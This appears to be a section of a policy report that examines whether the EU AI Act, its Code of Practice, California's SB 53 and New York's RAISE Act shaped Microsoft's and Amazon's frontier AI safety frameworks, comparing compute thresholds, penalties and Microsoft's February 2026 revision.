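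The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but it cites version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, issued in February 2026, as a specific example.

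Microsoft's promise that it "will pause" if it can't reduce a risk is firmer than most. Given these reversals, though, it is weak evidence that Microsoft expected to need its framework soon for a dangerous model of its own. A promise to pause constrains a company very little until one of its models approaches a threshold, and the four companies that retreated were among those with the strongest models. Microsoft made its promise more than six months before it released MAI-1-preview.

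## Regulation as a third explanation

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta could weaken their promises to pause because the promises were voluntary. By December 2026, the EU required developers of the most capable models to manage severe risks, and California required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Neither duty applied when Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, so they weren't complying with a law, though they could have been preparing for one.

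### What the companies could see coming

The EU AI Act had been law since August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models that could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

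The requirement for a safety framework comes from the Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, rather than from the Act itself. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's safety chapter offers one way to comply with the duties for systemic-risk models, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

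The experts published a first draft in November 2024 and a second in December. Both called for a "Safety and Security Framework" describing how the developer would assess and reduce systemic risks. Anyone who followed the drafting therefore knew before the Paris summit that by August 2025 the EU would expect a document much like the one promised in Seoul. Developers had two more years for models already on sale by then, so Amazon had until August 2027 to bring Nova Premier into line.

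California came closer to setting a deadline before the summit. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and most of the bill would have taken effect on 1 January 2025. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut the model down.

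SB 1047 would also have affected Microsoft and Amazon as cloud providers, regardless of which models they trained themselves. Both companies would have had to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Critics objected to these know-your-customer rules, as well as to the shutdown requirement and new liability for harms (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. If either company had started drafting a framework that summer because of the bill, the veto removed that reason, but both companies still published one. California's next bill, SB 53, was still in committee in July 2025, under a title that named foundation models, whistleblowers and a public computing project called CalCompute, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York legislators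 introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, a month after the two frameworks came out.

In early February 2025, then, the EU's rules were the only ones on this list that either company could count on having to follow.

### The EU's lower compute figure

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer can contest this by arguing that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP. That figure had been common in American policy since October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report on models above it. SB 1047 and the first version of Microsoft's framework also used it.

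The estimates of training compute for Microsoft's own models show how much difference a factor of ten makes.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of the EU figure | Share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 8% | 0.8% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 70% | 7% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 2 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 200% to 400% | 20% to 40% |

MAI-Base-2's training compute is well above 10^25 FLOP and well below 10^26. The same is probably true of Amazon's Ergo, which has 55 billion active parameters. Ergo would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 30 trillion tokens, roughly the number Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1, but it would need 300 trillion to reach 10^26.

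The lower figure lends some support to the regulatory explanation. The cluster that Microsoft used for MAI-1-preview could have reached 10^25 FLOP in about 19 days, compared with 193 days for 10^26. In February 2025, Microsoft could reasonably have expected the EU's duties to cover its next large model as soon as they took effect in August.

But a company writing a framework for that purpose would hardly have set its compute trigger ten times higher than the EU's. Microsoft chose the American figure, which by then had no legal force because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and President Trump had revoked Biden's order on 20 January. The framework could still have covered an MAI model, since Microsoft also screened models that a team was optimizing for frontier capabilities. Even so, Microsoft didn't align the compute rule with EU law, though that would have been the easiest part of the framework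 to align.

### What they cited in February 2025

Neither company named a law in its first framework, but Microsoft wrote that better ways of assessing risk would be needed "if countries are to meaningfully calibrate risk thresholds and related governance requirements". So Microsoft expected governments to set thresholds and had a view on how they should do it. This is consistent with Microsoft hoping to influence the rules, though it doesn't show that Microsoft wrote the framework for that reason.

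Two months later, in its report under the G7's Hiroshima process, Microsoft wrote that it had found "significant overlap in core expectations" among frameworks for governing AI. A company that sees this overlap can use one document for several purposes. This may explain why Microsoft credited its framework to Seoul but also listed it, in its 2025 transparency report, among its preparations for regulation. That listing is the most direct evidence that Microsoft had regulation in mind. However, the transparency report came out after the framework, and companies often describe existing work as preparation once a law is close.

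There is less evidence that regulation explains Amazon's framework. Amazon credits only the Seoul commitments in the framework itself, and its July 2025 paper on Nova Premier refers to the Paris summit. The following January, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) again linked the framework to the Paris summit, although the EU's duties and SB 53 both applied by then.

A company may have considered the law even if its framework doesn't mention it. A company gets more credit for keeping a promise than for early compliance, and its lawyers may not want to suggest that a law covers its models. The Code was also still a draft, so citing it would have tied the framework to a text that might change.

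### The laws that arrived

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a working group to propose a policy for frontier models. The group reported in June 2025, and SB 53, a much narrower bill than SB 1047, incorporated its recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the National Law Review reported.

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that these companies must write, implement and publish a frontier AI framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Companies must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

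| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025; the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Final since July 2025; voluntary | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
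| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The California figure comes from Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, and the New York figures from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits. The European penalty is far larger, since 3% of Microsoft's revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year is about $8.5 billion.

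The American laws may not require Microsoft or Amazon to have a framework. Both easily pass the revenue test, but neither is publicly known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains for New York, so a total based on pre-training alone would be too low. Under the RAISE Act, a company also becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold, so either company could already qualify because of a model the public doesn't know about.

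### Microsoft's revision of February 2026

Microsoft explains its second version as a one-year update "following finalization of" the EU Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53. The main changes are these:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Models that Microsoft screens | Those expected or intended to have frontier capabilities, and any above 10^26 FLOP in pre-training | Those in scope of frontier-model laws |
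| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Screened if fine-tuning uses more than a third of the base model's compute |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattack, autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Repeat screening | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risks |
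| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | On adoption, where appropriate | Within 30 days, if material |

The new scope rule covers more large models and may cover fewer small ones. MAI-Base-2 would not have met the old compute trigger, but it exceeds the EU's figure, so it comes into scope if Microsoft offers it in Europe. MAI-Thinking-1 may fall short of the EU's figure. Its estimated 7 × 10^24 FLOP excludes reinforcement learning, and the model reaches the EU's figure only if that added another 3 × 10^24. If reinforcement learning added less, the revised framework probably never required Microsoft to screen the model, which would explain why Microsoft AI published neither a screening result nor a rating.

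Microsoft also dropped the rule that a model had to be screened if staff intended or expected it to have frontier capabilities. That rule could cover a small model with one dangerous strength, such as MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which Microsoft AI says beats GPT-6 Astra on a hacking benchmark. The revised framework doesn't call for screening that model unless a law covers it or Microsoft made it by heavily fine-tuning another model.

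Microsoft also removed the footnote that defined "frontier capabilities." A model that shows these capabilities in screening must still go on to the deeper assessment. The old definition was narrow, but without a published one, Microsoft can decide case by case which results call for tests on weapons and cyberattacks.

Microsoft's fine-tuning rule comes almost directly from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Under those guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Microsoft adopted both the fraction and the default. The default is nearly half the compute that Microsoft AI used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1, so ordinary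 fine-tuning of a partner model will almost never reach it. The rule does settle part of an earlier uncertainty, because it brings a partner model into the framework once Microsoft has retrained it heavily enough.

The two new dangers are also on the EU's list. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) specifies four systemic risks: weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft describes loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down, and harmful manipulation as the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs at scale.

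Microsoft has not set levels for either danger. It says it is researching how to evaluate models for these risks before deployment and what "risk acceptance criteria" to apply. Its release procedure still depends on a rating of low or medium, and evaluators can't rate a model low or medium for loss of control if nobody has defined those levels. But Measure 4.1 of the Code, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one that the model has not reached. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the Code in August 2025. Microsoft may have given the Commission more detail in private, since the Code requires companies to share their frameworks with regulators but generally lets them publish only a summary.

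Some of the changes make Microsoft's framework more demanding. Staff must now model specific scenarios, including who might misuse a model and which technical obstacles would stop them. They also screen models again after post-training, and look for new dangers through open-ended red-teaming and records of past incidents. Microsoft now promises to report to regulators as the law requires and to disclose, where applicable, how much outsiders took part in its tests.

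Microsoft, however, relaxed its promise of a review every six months to match the yearly minimum set by SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It writes that it changed the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations".

### Amazon's unchanged framework

Amazon appears not to have published a revised framework or a separate document for complying with SB 53. METR's list of published policies showed no update from the company in December 2025. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues still used the three original dangers in their January 2026 report on Nova 2 Lite. Amazon had promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, so a first review was due by February 2026, but it could have kept that promise without changing the document.

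Anthropic, by contrast, published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 and explained that it was separate from its voluntary policy. A company that does this can keep or change its voluntary promises without affecting its legal position. Amazon could also have given the Commission a framework under the EU Code without publishing it.

Amazon's 2025 document already covers much of what the newer rules require, including thresholds and security for model weights. It does not cover loss of control or harmful manipulation, and it does not specify how the company would report an incident to a regulator. It also omits internal use, which matters more now because New York treats internal use as a separate danger. From 2027, the state will require large developers to regularly submit a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Infobae's *Nueva York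 exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the summaries are due every three months.

If Amazon had written its framework mainly to prepare for regulation, it would probably have updated it when the regulation arrived. The lack of an update is only weak evidence against that explanation, because Amazon may have decided that the American laws don't yet apply to it or that a private document is enough.

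### Reading the first versions in the light of the second

Microsoft's revision is good evidence that law shaped the framework in 2026. It can't show that law also produced the framework in 2025, since a company can write a document for one reason and revise it for another. The revision is still a useful comparison because it shows what the framework looks like when Microsoft works from legal texts. It names the laws, takes its scope from them and adopts their schedule, none of which the first version does.

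The most telling difference between the frameworks and the EU Code is in the dangers they list. The Code's first draft, in November 2024, already included loss of control as well as persuasion and manipulation. Three months later, Microsoft and Amazon both left these out. When Microsoft added them in 2026, it wrote only short passages explaining that its research was continuing. A company preparing for the Code could easily have included such passages in its first version, so their absence suggests that neither company was working from the draft.

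Supporters of the regulatory explanation can reply that Microsoft prepares for laws early. It issued its revision more than ten months before the RAISE Act takes effect. The change log describes the Act as final, although Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the final version until 27 March 2026, according to Infobae. If Microsoft could act that early in 2026, it might have done the same in 2025. In 2026, however, Microsoft named the law it was preparing for, whereas in 2025 it named the Seoul commitments. It kept the sentence about those commitments in the revision, even though it edited the same page to remove a description of the framework as a "first version".

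Similarities between the first frameworks and the later laws are also weaker evidence than they look, because lawmakers borrowed from the companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the stricter state bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. SB 53, for example, requires developers to describe their thresholds, two years after Anthropic first published some. Amazon promised an annual review of its framework in February 2025, before California or New York had enacted the same interval, though a reader comparing the documents today might conclude that Amazon had copied the law.

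Other companies' revisions suggest that legal deadlines have an effect when they are close. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the European and American compliance dates approached. Microsoft revised its framework in the same period. But Microsoft and Amazon had published their first versions almost six months before the nearest comparable legal date, 2 August 2025.
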